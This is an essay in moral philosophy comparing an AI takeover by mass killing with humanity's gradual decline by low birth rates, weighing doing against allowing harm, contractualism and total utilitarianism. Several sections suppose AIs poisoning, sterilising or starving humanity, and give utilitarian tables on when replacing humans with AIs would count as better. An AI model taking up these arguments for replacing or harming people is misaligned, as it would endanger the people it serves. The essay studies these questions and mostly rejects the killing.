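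Frances Kamm distinguishes killing from letting die by what the victim loses. Someone who is left to die loses only the life they would have had with the other person's help, whereas a murder victim loses a life that did not depend on the murderer. Kamm also distinguishes the two by who imposes on whom. A driver who swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian avoids imposing on the pedestrian, while a driver who has to hit the tree to save a pedestrian from some other danger is imposed on.

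On this view, active replacement takes from people lives that they have independently of their killer. This is plainly true today, but it would be less clear after AIs had taken over farming and medicine, because an AI system that stopped supplying food would take away only lives that its own work sustained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kamm's view that some killings share these features with letting die and are then morally equivalent to it. This is uncomfortable for a population that depends on machines, because killing its members could then be no worse than letting them die, unless they own the machines and the farms.

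### Responsible agents

Samuel Scheffler defends the distinction without saying exactly where to draw it. He argues that anyone who accepts a moral requirement sees themselves as having to control their own conduct, which is something they do rather than let happen. They therefore already give special importance to what they do. He then argues that moral requirements must reflect this importance. If people were morally required only to produce the best outcome, their agency would count merely as a means to it. But people also blame one another, and whether someone deserves blame does not depend on whether blaming them would do any good.

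If Scheffler is right, an AI system that is a responsible agent cannot regard a massacre as just another route to the best available future. It must answer for the killing in a way that it need not answer for every death it could have prevented. The argument's weak point is that standing by can also be an exercise of control. A government that studies the birth rate and decides to do nothing has regulated its conduct as deliberately as one that acts. Scheffler gives people reason to take special responsibility for their decisions, but it is less clear why they should care more about decisions to act than about decisions to refrain.

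The killer in active replacement may also not be a responsible agent. Kamm has pointed out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can, so arguments that begin with the victim, such as Quinn's and Woollard's objections to the killing, still apply. Arguments that begin with the agent's point of view may not apply to a machine that has no experiences.

Woollard permits people to allow harm because their bodies and belongings are their own. An AI system with nothing of its own would lack this permission. In passive succession, it might therefore be wrong for the AI to stand by while humanity dwindled, even if the same inaction was permissible for the couples. Neither Kamm nor Woollard discusses this odd consequence, but it follows naturally from the idea that the permission protects what belongs to the agent.

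### Whether happy AIs could justify the killing

If the total happiness of the AIs that replaced humanity far exceeded what humanity would have enjoyed, would that justify the massacre?

Shelly Kagan noticed that the doctrine alone does not settle whether you may harm one person to save others. Suppose you are driving to a beach to rescue five people from the tide, and the only path is so narrow that you would have to run over someone walking on it. Most people think you must stop. But driving on would also do good, because it would save five people, and the doctrine compares doing harm only with allowing harm, not with doing good. The judgment that you must stop therefore needs a second principle, which MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, call the Harm Benefit Asymmetry: reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit others by the same amount.

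Given both principles, AI happiness is a weak justification for killing. The five people on the beach exist and will drown if nobody comes. Most of the AIs that would fill the cities afterwards do not exist yet, and if nobody creates them, no one is deprived of the lives they would have had. If it is wrong to kill one person to save five, it is hard to see how killing one to create five could be permissible.

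However, few defenders of the doctrine think that its constraints are absolute. Woollard describes them as significant but says that strong enough considerations can override them. She also warns that people would have authority over their bodies in name only if it disappeared whenever something important was at stake. Many philosophers would set a threshold of benefit above which causing harm becomes permissible.

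The supposed gain from the killing matters a great deal. Suppose ten billion AIs replace humanity, and count every hundred years of an AI's existence as one life. The table shows how many extra AI lives there would be for each of the eight billion people killed.

| What the killing gains | Extra AI lives | Per person killed |
|---|---|---|
| AIs take over 960 years sooner | 96 billion | 12 |
| A million years of AI life that would not otherwise happen | 100 trillion | 12,500 |
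| A billion years of AI life that would not otherwise happen | 100 quadrillion | 12.5 million |

The first row is the right one for comparing the two routes, because passive succession leads to the same AI civilisation. A massacre would only bring it forward, by about 960 years if each generation is 0.6 times the size of the last. Even the figure of 12 is too high, because AIs would already be multiplying during the decline and the massacre would also prevent about 12 billion human births. A gain this small would pass only a very low threshold.

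The other rows apply if killing people is the only way for AIs to flourish at all. A billion years is a reasonable figure, since MacAskill and Mogensen cite an estimate that the Earth will stay hospitable to complex life for another 0.9 to 1.5 billion years. Someone whose threshold is a million lives for each person killed would then have to permit the massacre, and so would someone whose threshold is ten million.

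A defender who finds this unacceptable can avoid it in several ways. One is to say that only preventing harm can override the constraint, however many happy lives the killing might create. Another is to refuse to add up benefits to different individuals. A living person's claim not to be killed then looks much stronger than any single AI's interest in existing. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that scepticism about adding up benefits in this way conflicts with the case for giving priority to the far future, which relies on astronomical totals. A third is to make the constraint absolute, which would forbid killing one innocent person even to save everyone else. The first option is the easiest to accept, because it still lets the constraint be overridden in emergencies.

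### Rachels's two cousins

The best-known attack on the doctrine is Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). In its example, Smith will inherit a fortune if his young cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones had behaved no better than Smith. If so, killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and when a killing seems worse, something else about it must be the reason.

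Most people find it hard to see a moral difference between the two men, but Scott Hill argues that the cases do not match. Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith could not merely let his cousin die, because his cousin was in no danger. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him instead of letting him drown. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than both Smith and Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

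An AI system that killed everyone, knowing that humanity was already dying out, would resemble the third man. But the judgment about him is less certain than Hill needs it to be. He shortens the boy's life by a few minutes, while Smith shortens his cousin's by decades, and some people will think that makes the third man's crime no worse than Smith's.

Kamm tests the original pair differently, by supposing that killing the guilty man would bring the boy back to life. She claims it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones, which suggests that people do see a difference between the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives another reply, that both men are so malicious that their malice may obscure a smaller difference between killing and letting die.

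Kagan's objection would hold even if Smith and Jones were equally bad. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters morally, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. That would be true if moral factors simply added up, but they may combine in other ways.

For example, suppose an unjustified death scores 100 points of wrongness, and a good reason subtracts its full value if someone allows the death but only a tenth of its value if they cause it. Smith and Jones have no good reason, so both score 100. Bob has a reason worth 90, because his own life is at stake. He scores 10 if he drives past Victor and 91 if he pushes the boulder onto him. Causing a death is therefore much worse than allowing it in Bob's case, but no worse in the case of Smith and Jones. The numbers are made up, but they show how Quinn could accept everything Rachels thinks about the two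 cousins and still keep the doctrine.

Kagan's objection also applies to the doctrine's defenders, who cannot use Bob and the boulder to show that the distinction matters in every case. Like Smith and Jones, the two infertility laboratories have the same aim and no good excuse. Someone could consistently think the laboratories equally bad and still think that a massacre is much harder to justify than letting an asteroid hit.

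Trolley cases pose a separate problem. Judith Jarvis Thomson changed Foot's tram story so that a bystander, not the driver, can turn the runaway vehicle away from five people and towards one. Many people think the bystander may turn it, although this means killing one person rather than letting five die. Thomson agreed at first but later changed her mind. Derek Parfit took such cases to show that it makes no difference which group a threat is already heading towards. Kamm replies with a case in which there are five people on each track. If causing and allowing death were equivalent, the bystander could toss a coin, but Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must leave the trolley alone.

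This case is almost the same as the train experiment by Spranca and colleagues. They treated the judgment that switching is worse as a sign of bias, while Kamm treats it as evidence for the doctrine.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who accepts both the doctrine and the Harm Benefit Asymmetry should hardly ever do anything. They do not dispute what the doctrine implies about the boulder and bathtub cases.

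Their argument starts with a drive to the supermarket. The car slightly delays other traffic, and some of the people it delays will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. That child then affects the timing of what other people do, including when they conceive, and after a few generations many people exist who would not have existed without the trip.

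Some of the people who exist because of the trip to the supermarket will kill others. American motorists have three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so roughly one motorist in 100 will be in a fatal accident. The trip will eventually cause many deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and prevent about as many by replacing people who would have driven badly.

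A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can let these effects cancel out, but someone who accepts the two principles cannot. For example, a death you cause might count as −2 and a death you allow as −1, while saving a life counts as +1 whether you save it or let someone else do so. MacAskill and Mogensen defend counting both kinds of saving equally with a case in which a vial of medicine could save one person if you use it or five if someone else does. You should obviously hand it over, so benefits do not count for more because you produce them yourself.

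Now suppose that some distant event is equally likely to end a life or save one, whether you drive or stay at home. If you drive, you cause whatever happens, and the expected value is ½ × (−2) + ½ × (+1) = −0.5. If you stay at home, you merely allow it, and the expected value is ½ × (−1) + ½ × (+1) = 0. Over a thousand such events, driving is worse by 500 points, far more than the groceries are worth. The same calculation applies to nearly everything else you might do, including saving a child's life, because the child's descendants will have distant effects too. This implies that you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and take it as a reason to reject at least one of the principles behind it.

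One reply is that people are not responsible for what they cannot foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that this cannot mean ignoring every unlikely result. Even if you could ignore a small chance that pressing a button would kill one person, you should reconsider on learning that it might kill a million. Another reply is that the deaths come about through other people's choices. But it is wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator even if a competitor would otherwise sell them, and the natural explanation is that the seller takes part in the harm.

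*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an online essay, proposes a narrower notion of causing, under which a mother's marriage caused her child's birth but the mother's schoolteacher did not. This fits ordinary speech, but it is less clear how to draw the line, since people do count as killers when they start a long and mysterious process that they know will end in a death.

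The most promising reply is Charlotte Unruh's argument in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) that when someone's behaviour does not raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Driving to the supermarket will cause deaths, but it is as likely to save any particular future person as to kill them. The trip makes nobody's prospects worse, so the extra weight against doing harm does not apply, and the −2 in the calculation above becomes −1.

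MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a similar reply and rejected it. In their example, a town can buy an ambulance whose onboard AI will not brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance makes everyone safer. They think using it would still be wrong, which suggests that lowering everyone's risk does not remove the constraint against doing harm.

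The ambulance example is not decisive. Health services offer treatments with rare fatal side effects because they lower each patient's overall risk, and few people think this violates anyone's rights. The ambulance may seem worse because it runs down a particular person in plain view. Unruh's principle also gives a sensible answer about Ritov and Baron's vaccine. If the vaccine is less deadly than the flu, it lowers a child's risk, so the doctrine gives a parent no special reason to refuse it. A defender of the doctrine can therefore agree with Baron that refusing is a mistake.

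Active replacement raises every living person's risk of dying within a month to 100%, so on Unruh's version the constraint against killing them keeps its full strength. A couple who have only one child, by contrast, do not raise anyone's risk of anything.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another way to avoid paralysis, which would matter more for passive succession. The long-run harms of an action outweigh its benefits only if the benefits are short-term. Someone trying to improve the whole future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction, has a long-run benefit to weigh against those harms. But to avoid paralysis this way, people would have to devote practically their entire lives to such work. They could then no longer justify standing by as humanity dwindled by saying they were merely allowing it, unless they thought a future full of happy AIs was just as good.

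## The view that killing, force and consent make the difference

Other philosophers object to active replacement without relying on the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. They think the massacre is worse because living people lose their lives without their consent. In the slow decline, people live out ordinary lives and decide for themselves how many children to have. On this view, deliberately letting eight billion people starve would be about as hard to defend as poisoning them.

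### Who could object to extinction

This view is clearest in contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. Roughly, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People can reject a principle only for reasons of their own, such as how it would burden them. Suppose a factory wants to empty its waste into a river. A villager downstream can object that the water will make her ill, and the owner can object that clean disposal is expensive. Her objection is stronger, so the dumping is wrong. Even if a thousand shareholders would each lose a penny, their losses can't be added together to outweigh her illness. Damage to the river is not in itself a reason to reject a principle.

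In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this theory to human extinction. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She concluded that only the last two count, because the others give no particular person grounds for complaint.

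The first reason fails because merely possible people have no complaint. If they are never conceived, no one has missed out on a life. Finneron-Burns adds that if they could complain, it would be impossible to avoid doing wrong. Every combination of a sperm and an egg is a possible person, and a woman can carry only one every nine months. Even a couple who had as many children as they could would wrong the thousands or millions of possible people they left uncreated.

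*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes a similar position, which holds that extinction is in itself neither better nor worse than survival. On this view, what matters is doing the best we can for each person who exists or ever will. People who will exist therefore count, including the last humans, but we have no duty to bring anyone into existence.

The second reason, the loss of civilisation, fails because it is not a loss to anyone in particular, except to living people who are distressed to know it is coming, and Finneron-Burns counts their distress as psychological harm. This reason would be weak in the AI cases anyway, because on either route AIs would keep the cities running and could carry on with science and music.

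In a footnote, Finneron-Burns says she treats causing and allowing extinction interchangeably. She accepts that causing an outcome may sometimes be worse than allowing it, but does not find the distinction important for human extinction. Contractualism alone does not settle whether the distinction matters, because people asked to help can object too, and their objections are strong if helping would be a great burden. But hardly any burden on the helper could outweigh everyone else's death, so the distinction matters little here.

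She also discusses an objection based on Crake, a character in Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* who sets out to kill humanity to protect the environment. If Crake cannot live a fulfilling life while people are ruining the planet, he may have a personal reason to kill them, of the kind contractualism recognises. Finneron-Burns answers that each victim's reason not to be killed is surely stronger. The same answer applies to an engineer whose life's ambition is for AIs to inherit the Earth.

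*How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) calls positions like this one equivalence views because, on these positions, extinction is only as bad or wrong as the process of Going Extinct. Kellis and Torres imagine one world with 11 billion people and another with 10 billion. A catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, so it ends humanity only in the second. On an equivalence view, the two catastrophes are equally bad, and someone who caused both would have done no additional wrong in the second world. On such a view, if everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity's end would be neither bad nor wrong, and health workers might even have a duty to supply the contraceptives.

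Many people will find that hard to accept. Kellis and Torres themselves think a long future for humanity would be good if the lives in it were worthwhile, though not something to pursue no matter what had to be sacrificed for it. Equivalence views differ from theories that judge only the resulting world mainly over whether it is a loss if possible lives are never lived.

### Killing off and dying out

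In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar distinguishes two ways a species can go extinct. In "killing-extinction", its members die early until none remain. In "dying-extinction", they reach the natural end of their lives and nobody replaces them. Benatar thinks that anyone who brings about killing-extinction without proper justification does wrong. When someone dies of natural causes after a full life, we may regret the death, but nobody has wronged them.

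Benatar believes that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that humanity's extinction would be an improvement. He welcomes the result of both routes but still condemns the killing, so his objection cannot depend on extinction being bad.

Benatar's distinction also differs from the one between doing and allowing. He counts a species as killed off even if natural causes kill its members, so the ignored asteroid would cause a killing-extinction, and secretly making everyone infertile would cause a dying-extinction.

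Some critics doubt that Benatar can consistently object to killing. Klampfer (2024) argues in *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths* that if life is as bad as Benatar believes, death is still a better choice than living. C. J. Leak (2026) compares a person's life if it continues after some moment with the same life if it ends there. On this comparison, death deprives the person overall only if the remaining years would have contained enough good. Benatar answers that a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting, because a living person already has an interest in going on. That is a difficult position to hold alongside such a bleak view of life. People who think most lives are good can distinguish between ending a life and not starting one without this difficulty.

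### Four ways to end humanity

Combining Benatar's contrast with the difference between acts and omissions gives four cases. In each, a group of engineers wants AIs to have the planet.

- **Mass killing** (an act, with early deaths): the engineers poison everyone.
- **Secret sterilisation** (an act, without early deaths): they add a drug to the world's water that makes everyone infertile and has no other effect. The last humans die of old age.
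- **Leaving people to starve** (an omission, with early deaths): a volcanic winter ruins the harvests. The engineers run automated greenhouses that could feed everyone at little cost, but they keep the food.
- **Chosen childlessness** (an omission, without early deaths): everyone freely decides not to have children. The engineers could afford a campaign to change people's minds, but they don't run one.

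| Case | Killing, force and consent | Omission bias | Doctrine of Doing and Allowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killing | Gravely wrong, because everyone loses their life | Gravely wrong | Gravely wrong, and the hardest to justify |
| Secret sterilisation | Seriously wrong, because nobody agreed to it | As bad as letting a natural infertility virus spread for the same purpose | Hard to justify, because it interferes with people's bodies |
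| Leaving people to starve | About as wrong as mass killing | As bad as mass killing | Easier to justify than mass killing, but perhaps as blameworthy when there is no good reason for it |
| Chosen childlessness | Wrongs nobody | The lost future counts as fully as if someone had caused the loss | Permissible, because a duty to have children would put people's bodies at others' service |

All three views condemn the mass killing, so that case does not distinguish them. The starvation case distinguishes them less than one might expect, because a starving person has as much at stake as a poisoned one, and the engineers' only reason not to share the food is that it would spoil their plans. Even Foot counted deliberately starving a child as murder.

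The views lead to different conclusions once helping others requires a serious sacrifice. If the greenhouses could feed only the engineers, then under the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing they could keep their food but could not kill other people to get food. On the omission-bias view, the difference between those two choices does not matter morally in itself. A contractualist would compare what each person stood to lose, and might agree with the doctrine.

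The sterilisation case, a version of which psychologists have used in an experiment, is harder for this view because nobody dies early. If early death were the only objection to mass killing, secretly sterilising people would be as innocent as people choosing not to have children, and almost nobody believes that. The view therefore has to include force and consent as well as killing.

Under contractualism, each sterilised person can object that someone has altered their body without asking and taken away a choice that was theirs to make. The objection is strongest for people who wanted children, some of whom will spend years trying to conceive. It is weaker for a woman who never wanted any, but she can still object that the decision was hers. Even Benatar, who thinks nobody should have children, defends a legal right to reproductive freedom, at least for now. Sterilisation is still a lesser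 wrong than mass killing, because its victims keep their lives and most of what they value.

However, appealing to force brings back the doing–allowing distinction, which this view seemed not to need. The laboratory that keeps quiet about a natural infertility virus has forced nothing on anyone, yet everyone ends up just as infertile as if it had released the virus. Someone who thinks releasing the virus is much worse *because it uses force* relies on something very close to the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, since forcing something on people is a way of doing harm.

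Finneron-Burns can avoid this because, on her approach, people object equally strongly to losing the ability to have children in both cases, and the second laboratory could very easily have warned them. She could therefore condemn both laboratories about equally. But anyone who avoids the doctrine this way must give up the idea that force matters in itself and say instead that losing control over one's own life is what matters.

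The disagreement about chosen childlessness is over whether anyone has lost something, not over acts and omissions. Someone who regards the judgment as omission bias thinks that humanity has lost something valuable and that standing by does not excuse the loss. A contractualist thinks there is no one who has lost it.

### Whether people choose small families

Chosen childlessness is an idealised case. Real birth rates are low partly because people have fewer children than they want. In a survey by UNFPA (2025), the United Nations' reproductive health agency, and the polling firm YouGov, one in five people across 14 countries did not expect to have the number of children they wanted. UNFPA's *The fertility fallacy* (2025) reports that most of them expected to have fewer, or none at all. Money was the most obvious obstacle, with 39 per cent of people naming financial limits as the main reason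 for having fewer children than they would like, according to UN News' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025).

A larger survey in 2026 covered 108,926 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. UNFPA's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026) reports that, among childless respondents aged 35 to 39, 79 per cent of men and 72 per cent of women wanted to become parents. Across the whole survey, 72 per cent rated economic and housing constraints as an important barrier to having children. According to UNFPA's *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (2026), the respondents were all internet users and do not represent the population of any country or of the world. Rating something as an important barrier also does not necessarily mean that it prevented a birth.

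The population might decline far more slowly if everyone had the family they wanted. Two children was the most common ideal in five of the survey's seven regional groups, according to UNFPA's *Findings Overview* (2026). If women everywhere had two children on average, each generation would be about 95 per cent as large as the last, since replacement is about 2.1. A population of 8 billion would then take about 326 generations, or nearly 10,000 years, to fall below 1,000. If each generation were 0.6 times as large as the last, it would take 960 years. Many people in sub-Saharan Africa want more than two children, so if everyone's wishes came true, humanity might not shrink at all.

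This weakens the claim that passive succession is consensual. If the average woman wants two children and has 1.26, most of the shortfall below replacement consists of children people wanted but did not have.

A defender can reply that an unmet wish is very different from force. If a couple can't afford a second child, no one has interfered with their bodies, and they still decide how to spend the money they have. They may well have a complaint against a government that let rents climb out of reach. But that complaint is about their own family, and would be just as strong if the world's population were growing. It is also much smaller than a murder victim's complaint, and contractualists do not usually let many small complaints add up to outweigh a large one.

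Not all obstacles are morally alike, though. If the engineers bought up the world's housing so that couples could not afford children, the couples would still be making choices, but the engineers would have arranged those choices to get the result they wanted. That is much closer to secret sterilisation than to chosen childlessness.

### What the last generations would suffer

Benatar describes two ways a falling population can make people's lives worse. If births fall quickly, there are too few young adults to support the old. Later, the population becomes so small that some things are no longer possible. In Benatar's extreme example, Adam and Eve never have children, so Eve has no human company after Adam dies.

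The first problem could be severe. Suppose everyone lives to 90, a generation lasts 30 years, and each generation is 0.6 times the size of the last. For every 100 people aged 30 to 60, there would be 167 people over 60 and 60 under 30. A stable population would have 100 in each group. The imbalance would last as long as the decline did, so it would burden dozens of generations, not only the last.

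In UN News' *Why lower fertility does not have to mean economic decline* (2026), a senior UN economist calls fears of a demographic time bomb unwarranted. That assessment is reassuring about today's ageing societies, but less reassuring about a steep decline lasting nine centuries.

Benatar expects society to break down gradually for the final generation, with no younger people to grow crops, keep order, run hospitals or bury the dead. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that he treats humanity too abstractly and neglects how bad these burdens would be and who would bear them. The criticism is fair. Frail people without families and people living in the places that emptied first would probably suffer most.

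AIs could make a large difference here by keeping the farms and hospitals running to the end. They would find it harder to remove the other burden Benatar mentions, that the last people would see their hopes for a future beyond themselves come to nothing. It is also unclear whether AIs would be good enough company for the last few humans.

The last people will exist, so they can complain in a way that merely possible people cannot. But larger families in earlier generations, like the trip to the supermarket, would have changed who was born later, so the last people cannot say that the decline made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Finneron-Burns's version of contractualism still allows their complaint, because it holds that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. An old man whom earlier generations left without care can object to the neglect, even if he would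 not have been born had they acted differently.

He could not reasonably demand that women be forced to bear children so that he had company, because that would burden them far more than loneliness burdens him. But he could reasonably expect earlier generations to leave working hospitals, reliable machines and enough savings, since the burden on each of them would be much smaller. On this view, people may have small families but may not ignore what happens to those who come after.

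Benatar also points out that whenever humanity ends, some generation will be the last. Delaying the end only passes these hardships to other people. The massacre does not avoid a last generation either, since its eight billion victims would be that generation.

### Whether billions of choices add up to consent

Even if every couple freely chose the size of its own family, nobody would have chosen the end of humanity. In the same way, every family on a small island might move to the mainland for good reasons and still be sorry to see the island empty.

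One reply is that nobody needs humanity's consent. Consent matters because the person who gives it is giving up a claim they have. A patient's consent lets a surgeon cut into her body, and a homeowner's lets a visitor in. A couple deciding not to have a second child need each other's agreement, but they aren't taking anything that belongs to the rest of humanity, and the species is not another person whose permission they need.

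This explains why a majority could not authorise the secret sterilisation. Even if 90 per cent of people voted for it, giving the drug to the other 10 per cent would still violate their bodies. In passive succession, by contrast, anyone who wants a large family may try to have one, and each generation can change course. A single vote to end humanity would deny that choice to people born after the vote.

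The reply is less convincing about people who want humanity to continue and would gladly help. Suppose many couples would have another child if they could count on good schools and on other families doing the same. No couple can bring this about alone, so their separate decisions leave them all with a result they didn't want. They could reasonably object to a government that saw the problem, could have coordinated a solution cheaply, and did nothing. The government would therefore have a duty to act, but this wouldn't oblige anyone to have children.

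Kaczmarek and Beard argue that human extinction would also breach obligations to past people, who made sacrifices for those who came later. Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that the idea of realising the benefits of a sacrifice is ambiguous. If a woman went hungry so that her children could go to school, her sacrifice may have achieved its purpose when they learned to read, or it may do so only as long as her descendants pass on what they learned. On the first reading, a childless descendant who dies peacefully a thousand years later has not let her down.

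## The view that only the resulting world matters

Active replacement and passive succession lead to the same world, one without humans where billions of AIs flourish for a very long time. Someone who judges actions only by their results has no separate objection to killing, force or the lack of consent. Early deaths and grief count because they are results too. But the massacre takes a month, while the world that follows may last for millions of years. If nearly everything of value lies in that later world, how it came about can make only a small difference. People who reason this way can still disagree about whether replacing humanity would be terrible or wonderful.

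### Three groups of views about extinction

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about human extinction into three groups. Nearly everyone in all three agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or die early against their will. They disagree about whether Being Extinct, the state afterwards, also matters.

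Torres imagines a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week, so that things get worse with every death. On equivalence views, things stop getting worse when the last person dies. On further-loss views, things become much worse at that point, because humanity's future is gone. On pro-extinctionist views, things improve, because a world without people is better than a world with them.

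| View | Active replacement | Passive succession |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because eight billion people die early | Not bad, if nobody suffers or dies early because of it |
| Further-loss | Terrible, mainly because of the lost future | Almost as bad, for the same reason |
| Pro-extinctionist | A terrible process that leads to a better state | Welcome |

The table, which leaves out any value in the AIs' own lives, shows that the route is nearly irrelevant only on further-loss views. The route is all that matters to an equivalence theorist, which Torres is "with some qualifications". Most pro-extinctionists also care a great deal about the route. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", rejects any method that would cut lives short. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group, is one of the few exceptions.

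Torres also imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If the AI used good arguments and coerced nobody, equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection, and most pro-extinctionists would be delighted. A further-loss theorist would call it a colossal tragedy. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already taken this position. He saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but thought that everyone refusing to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

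### Eight billion deaths and 500 trillion missing lives

Carl Sagan estimated that there could be 500 trillion future people, assuming that humanity lasts another ten million years, the population stays fixed and people live to 100. Ten million years is 100,000 such lifetimes, so his estimate implies a population of about five billion.

Active replacement kills eight billion people, equal to 0.0016 per cent of the 500 trillion future lives lost. If an early death counts the same as a life that never happens, the killing makes the loss worse by that fraction. Passive succession also allows about 12 billion more people to be born during the decline, if each generation is 0.6 times the size of the last. Including them, the two routes differ by 20 billion lives, or 0.004 per cent.

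Most people think killing someone is far worse than not creating someone. But even if each killing counted as much as 1,000 missing lives, the eight billion killings would add only 1.6 per cent to the loss. Each would have to count as much as 62,500 missing lives for the killings to matter as much as the lost future. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often use much larger numbers of future people. Torres cites their estimate of at least 10⁵⁸ digital people in the reachable universe, compared with which eight billion deaths would add almost nothing to the loss.

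Two outcomes can be "almost equally bad" and still differ in a way that matters. A firm that collapses owing £500 million is in almost the same position if someone has also stolen £8,000 from it, which is 0.0016 per cent of the debt. The theft still matters, and anyone who could prevent it without giving anything up should do so. Likewise, a further-loss theorist who had to choose between the two routes would choose the slow decline for the sake of the eight billion people alive today. So even on this view it is correct to judge active replacement as worse, but it would be a mistake to conclude that passive succession is only a minor loss.

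The percentages also depend on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. If it would have lasted only another thousand years at eight billion people, the massacre would prevent 80 billion future lives, and the killings would add 10 per cent to that loss. If low birth rates were going to end humanity anyway, the loss would be only the eight billion people killed and the 12 billion who would have been born during the decline.

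Someone who condemns the massacre but is indifferent to the decline may therefore be overlooking a loss too large to imagine, rather than showing omission bias. Torres illustrates this numbness to scale by noting that a killer's fourth murder feels far more significant than one more death in a war that has already killed almost two million people. But people may also be numb to eight billion deaths, so this tendency doesn't clearly favour either route.

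### When happy AIs make up for the loss

Some people who fear the loss of humanity's future would not count replacement by AIs as such a loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Torres points out that under this definition a massacre by AIs would be more like genocide than the end of humanity.

*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an AI takeover with an asteroid strike. The asteroid would destroy civilisation and everything it might have become, whereas after a takeover civilisation would continue under the AIs' control, and they might fill the universe with valuable lives. The essay concludes that an impartial utilitarian has no inherent reason to prefer a human future to an AI one.

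Total utilitarianism is the theory that the best outcome has the most well-being, added up over every being that can feel. Suppose ten billion AIs replace humanity and last for the same ten million years. If a hundred years of an AI's existence counts as one life, there will be 1,000 trillion AI lives in place of 500 trillion human ones.

| Value of an AI life (human life = 1) | Total value of the AI future | Compared with the human future |
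|---|---|---|
| 0 (AIs feel nothing) | 0 | 500 trillion worse |
| 0.25 | 250 trillion | 250 trillion worse |
| 0.5 | 500 trillion | Equal |
| 1 | 1,000 trillion | 500 trillion better |
| 10 | 10,000 trillion | 9,500 trillion better |

With these numbers, total utilitarianism favours replacing humanity by either route if an AI life is worth more than half a human one. The routes differ by 20 billion lives, which is too few to change that unless the two futures are almost exactly equal in value.

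Nobody knows whether AIs will feel anything, but that uncertainty does not necessarily rule out replacing humanity. A utilitarian would multiply the value of the AI future by the chance that AIs are conscious. If AI lives would be ten times as good as human lives, a chance of just over 10 per cent would be enough to favour replacement. A commenter on the Forum essay objected that valuing an AI civilisation as highly as a human one is a very strong claim. The reply was that an AI civilisation could be worth far more or far less, so neither should be the default. That is a fair answer to someone who assumes AI lives are worthless, but it does not justify risking humanity on the chance that they are valuable.

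Total utilitarianism could even rank the massacre above the decline. If the AI civilisation has a fixed end date, starting it 960 years sooner could add as many as 96 billion AI lives, while the massacre would mean 20 billion fewer human ones. If AI and human lives are equally valuable, the decline ranks higher only if the AI population averages at least four fifths of its final size while humanity dwindles. Many people will see this as a good reason to reject the theory, at least in such a strict form.

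### Sharing the world

The comparison so far assumes that the future belongs either to humans or to AIs. If both could flourish, there would be 1,500 trillion good lives, and even a total utilitarian would consider replacing humanity a loss. Replacement is the better outcome only if humans use up resources that would give AIs more well-being.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain why digital minds might get vastly more well-being than humans from the same resources. Such minds, which they call "super-beneficiaries", could be cheap to run, think much faster than a person, copy themselves quickly and perhaps feel pleasures more intense than any human can. Once they existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and "let humanity perish" when people were no longer useful. People would then die of want, which would be a third route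 to extinction.

Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this. They note that many ethical views treat giving away your own property as generous but optional, and giving away other people's as wrong. They compare three policies: all resources for humans, all for super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent for super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent for humans. For a total utilitarian, the third is about 99.99 per cent as good as possible. It may also be more than 90 per cent as good as possible for humans, because digital minds could create astronomical wealth. If the world became a million times richer, 0.01 per cent of its wealth would be 100 times everything humanity has today.

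This bargain is very attractive to anyone unsure which moral theory is right, and Shulman and Bostrom defend it partly as a hedge against moral error. A strict total utilitarian would still refuse it if there were a way to take everything, because 0.01 per cent of the AI future in the earlier example is 100 billion AI lives, more than the number of people a massacre would kill.

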